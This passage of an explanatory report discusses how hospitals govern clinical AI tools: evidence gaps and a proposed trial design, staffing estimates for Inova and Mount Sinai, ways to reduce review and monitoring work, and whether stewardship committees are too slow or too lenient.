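These studies show that monitoring can find faults and that staff sometimes correct them, but they can't show how long the faults would have lasted without monitoring or whether correcting them prevented any patient harm. El Arab and colleagues found no prospective trial of an intervention, and they describe no study that compared hospitals with and without a stewardship group on patient outcomes, faults found or tools withdrawn. By contrast, dozens of randomised trials have tested antibiotic stewardship.

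The review may have missed relevant evidence because El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or hospitals' own reports. A committee that withdraws a bad tool may also record the decision only in its minutes. The review is unlikely to have missed a large controlled comparison, though, because researchers would almost certainly have tried to publish it in a journal. The reviewers also did not register a protocol or formally grade the studies' quality.

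*From Model Failure to System Harm* concludes that researchers have documented many hazards of AI in health care but have rarely traced one from the model's output, through the clinician's response, to the patient.

### What a trial would look like

A trial could recruit hospitals that have no stewardship group and randomly assign half to start a programme now and half to start the same programme a year later. Random assignment would remove the advantage that rich hospitals have in ordinary comparisons. The programme would have to include staff time, because otherwise the trial would only test the effect of holding committee meetings.

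Deaths would be a poor main outcome for a trial. Suppose 2% of patients die and stewardship prevents one in every 100 of those deaths, which is optimistic for a programme that affects care only through the tools it corrects. Researchers would need about 7.6 million admissions in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a year's admissions at more than 300 hospitals the size of the 300-bed example, before allowing for differences between hospitals.

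Counting the faults each hospital reports would be easier but misleading, because a hospital that doesn't look for faults reports none. The number of tools withdrawn can also mislead, because a group that withdraws none may be negligent or may have refused the bad ones before purchase.

A better main outcome is the share of high-risk tools that still have a serious, uncorrected fault after a year. Outside auditors who don't know which hospitals have the programme would test ten tools in each hospital. If stewardship cuts the share from 20% to 10%, the trial needs about 200 tools in each group. Tools in the same hospital tend to share faults, so the researchers should allow for about 280, or roughly 30 hospitals in each group. The auditors would tell a hospital about any dangerous fault as soon as they had recorded it.

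Clinicians could then read the records of patients the faulty tools had affected and judge how many suffered avoidable harm. The researchers should also record how long each proposed tool waited for a decision, so that the trial measures harm from delays as well as from faults. Sixty hospitals is a realistic number, given that more than 2,000 answer the AHA survey, but the hospitals that most need a programme are also the least able to spare staff for research.

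### The workload at Inova and Mount Sinai

TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes two health systems with many tools to oversee. Inova Health, in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more every month. Mount Sinai, in New York, has more than 100 uses of AI and developed about a third of them itself. Its assurance laboratory, an independent internal team, tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before they go into use, and monitors them afterwards.

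Neither system has published its staff hours per tool. The following estimate therefore assumes that Inova adds exactly 12 features a month and retires none, that reviewing a new feature takes 20 hours, that monitoring one takes 16 hours a year, and that a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | 144 | 144 |
| Hours of review | 2,880 | 2,880 |
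| Average number of tools in use | 142 | 286 |
| Hours of monitoring | 2,272 | 4,576 |
| Total hours | 5,152 | 7,456 |
| Full-time posts | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Nearly three posts is affordable for a large health system. The second year is more worrying because monitoring work grows with every tool the system keeps, while review work stays the same. A committee that plans its staffing around the number of new proposals will be short-staffed within a year or two. Retiring 40 unused tools would save 640 hours a year and is probably the easiest saving available.

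The hours per tool could easily be too low. Robbie Freeman, Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, says assurance may involve mapping the workflow, designing and running tests, and setting up ongoing monitoring. For a tool like the deterioration alert, 20 hours would barely cover planning a silent run.

### Ways to reduce the work

#### Lighter review of low-risk tools

Sorting tools by risk modestly reduces the total hours of review and monitoring, but the better reason to do it is that high-risk tools get more attention. Suppose a fifth of Inova's tools are high-risk, three-tenths are medium-risk and half are low-risk. If reviewing each tool takes 60, 15 and 2 hours respectively, and monitoring it for a year takes 50, 12 and 1, the first-year total is about 4,500 hours. That is only 12% less than without sorting, but each high-risk tool gets three times as many hours.

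The savings also depend on putting tools in the right tier. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes a scheme with a quick review for applications from "known and trusted vendors" and a comprehensive one for higher-risk tools. A vendor's reputation is a weak reason for a quick review, since hundreds of hospitals trusted Epic when they adopted the flawed first version of its sepsis score.

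#### Software platforms

Inova and Mount Sinai both use a platform from the company Signal 1 that combines the inventory, the approval process and performance monitoring. Inova previously kept its inventory in spreadsheets and its ethics assessments in Word documents. Setting up separate measures for each tool took too long, so Inova and Signal 1 developed standard sets for different types of AI. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says these cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs, and staff add the rest.

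Standard measures save time, but the danger may lie in the remaining 5%. A standard set for risk scores would include sensitivity but might leave out events among unflagged patients, in which case successful treatment could look like a fault in the tool. The monitoring platform can also fail, and if its data connection breaks, many tools could wrongly appear stable at once.

If the platform halved monitoring time, Inova would save about 1,140 hours in the first year, worth $114,000 at $100 an hour. A licence that costs more than that would be worth buying only if the platform also found faults that staff would miss. No figures on such faults are available yet. Mount Sinai was six weeks into its project when TechTarget interviewed Freeman, and was still testing whether the platform could match its existing process with less work.

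The people who recommend platforms often have a stake in them. Inova is helping to develop Signal 1's product, so McManus has a reason to want it to succeed. Censinet sells risk-management software, and its chief executive used the CHIME survey to warn that managing AI agents with "manual spreadsheets" is "a recipe for failure". A small hospital with 15 tools could manage with a spreadsheet if somebody updates it, though spreadsheets may well be inadequate for 200.

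#### Shared services for small hospitals

A small hospital doesn't have enough monitoring work to fill a job. Fifteen tools that each need 16 hours of monitoring a year take 240 hours in total, or about an eighth of a full-time post, and few data scientists will take a post that small in a rural hospital. Ten such hospitals together need 2,400 hours, enough to employ one person full time and another part time.

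Sharing also removes repeated work. Suppose the ten hospitals use the same 15 products, and half of the monitoring for each product, such as reading release notes and testing new versions, needs doing only once, while the other half must be done at each hospital. The total falls to 1,320 hours, which one data scientist could do with time left for visits.

The hospitals would need a contract that covers access to patient data and sets which hospital's work comes first if two alerts fail on the same day. Each hospital should keep its own tool owners and the power to pause a tool, since an off-site data scientist can't tell whether a ward has enough nurses to score patients by hand. Monitoring rates are higher in multi-hospital systems, which suggests that sharing staff works, although these systems also have more money.

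The first such service will need funding. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong says she wants policymakers to make sure all hospitals have the resources to evaluate AI tools and use those that improve care. A state or hospital association could fund a data scientist for hospitals to share, which would cost much less than giving each hospital a grant.

#### Registries

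A registry that combines safety reports from many hospitals would add some paperwork and wouldn't save any of them time, but it can reveal harms too rare for one hospital to notice. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 10,000, fifty hospitals that each use it on 24,000 patients a year would together expect 120 cases a year, so even a low rate of reporting could reveal a pattern.

A registry also needs a count of the patients each tool was used on. Suppose 300 hospitals use version A of a score and send 30 reports, while 20 similar hospitals use version B and send 10. Version A has more reports, but version B has five times as many per hospital. *From model failure to system harm* notes that studies of devices on the market often lack reliable figures of this kind. It proposes that each report state the tool's version, what the user did, what happened to the patient and, where this can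 be defined, the number of patients exposed.

### Too slow or too lenient

Critics say that stewardship groups delay useful tools and that they approve everything. Both criticisms could be true of the same hospital, for example if its committee spends six months reviewing each proposal and then always approves it without changes.

Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) reports that proposals at prominent US health systems outnumber committee decisions by nearly three to two. A committee that receives 30 proposals a month and decides 20 would have a backlog of 120 after a year, which is six months' work. The figure comes from a press release for the company's governance playbook, so it needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with the growth at Inova.

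Everson and colleagues' study gives some evidence that more careful hospitals adopt generative AI later. Hospitals that did all three checks on most or all of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely than hospitals that did one check to be using generative AI already, rather than planning to use it within a year. The comparison adjusts for other differences, such as ownership and record system, but it can't prove that the checks caused the delay.

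The unadjusted figures suggest that hospitals that did all three checks were delaying generative AI rather than rejecting it. Of these hospitals, 40% already used it and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one check, 61% used it and 18% planned to. In both groups, about 80% of hospitals either used it or planned to.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the hospital learns from it. If the deterioration alert worked as hoped, it would prevent about 35 events a month, so about 210 preventable events would occur during the six-month silent run. That is a lot, but the hospital would get local figures in return. If the proposal then waited three months for a place on the agenda, about 105 more preventable events would occur and the hospital would learn nothing. A stewardship group should therefore record testing time and waiting time separately, and cut waiting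 time first.

Evidence on whether committees approve everything is mostly anecdotal. CommonSpirit's committee has refused proposals and dropped a vendor, while the options listed for North Country's committee don't include outright refusal. The AHA thinks many health systems still need to strengthen their governance so that it can block bad decisions. People may withdraw or correct weak proposals before the vote, so a committee with a high approval rate isn't necessarily lenient.

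The CHIME survey points to a third possibility, that a committee can neither delay nor stop tools because it has no documented power to approve them before use. This may be more common than either of the other two. A hospital with such a committee would gain more from requiring an inventory entry before IT staff connect a tool than from making its review faster or stricter.
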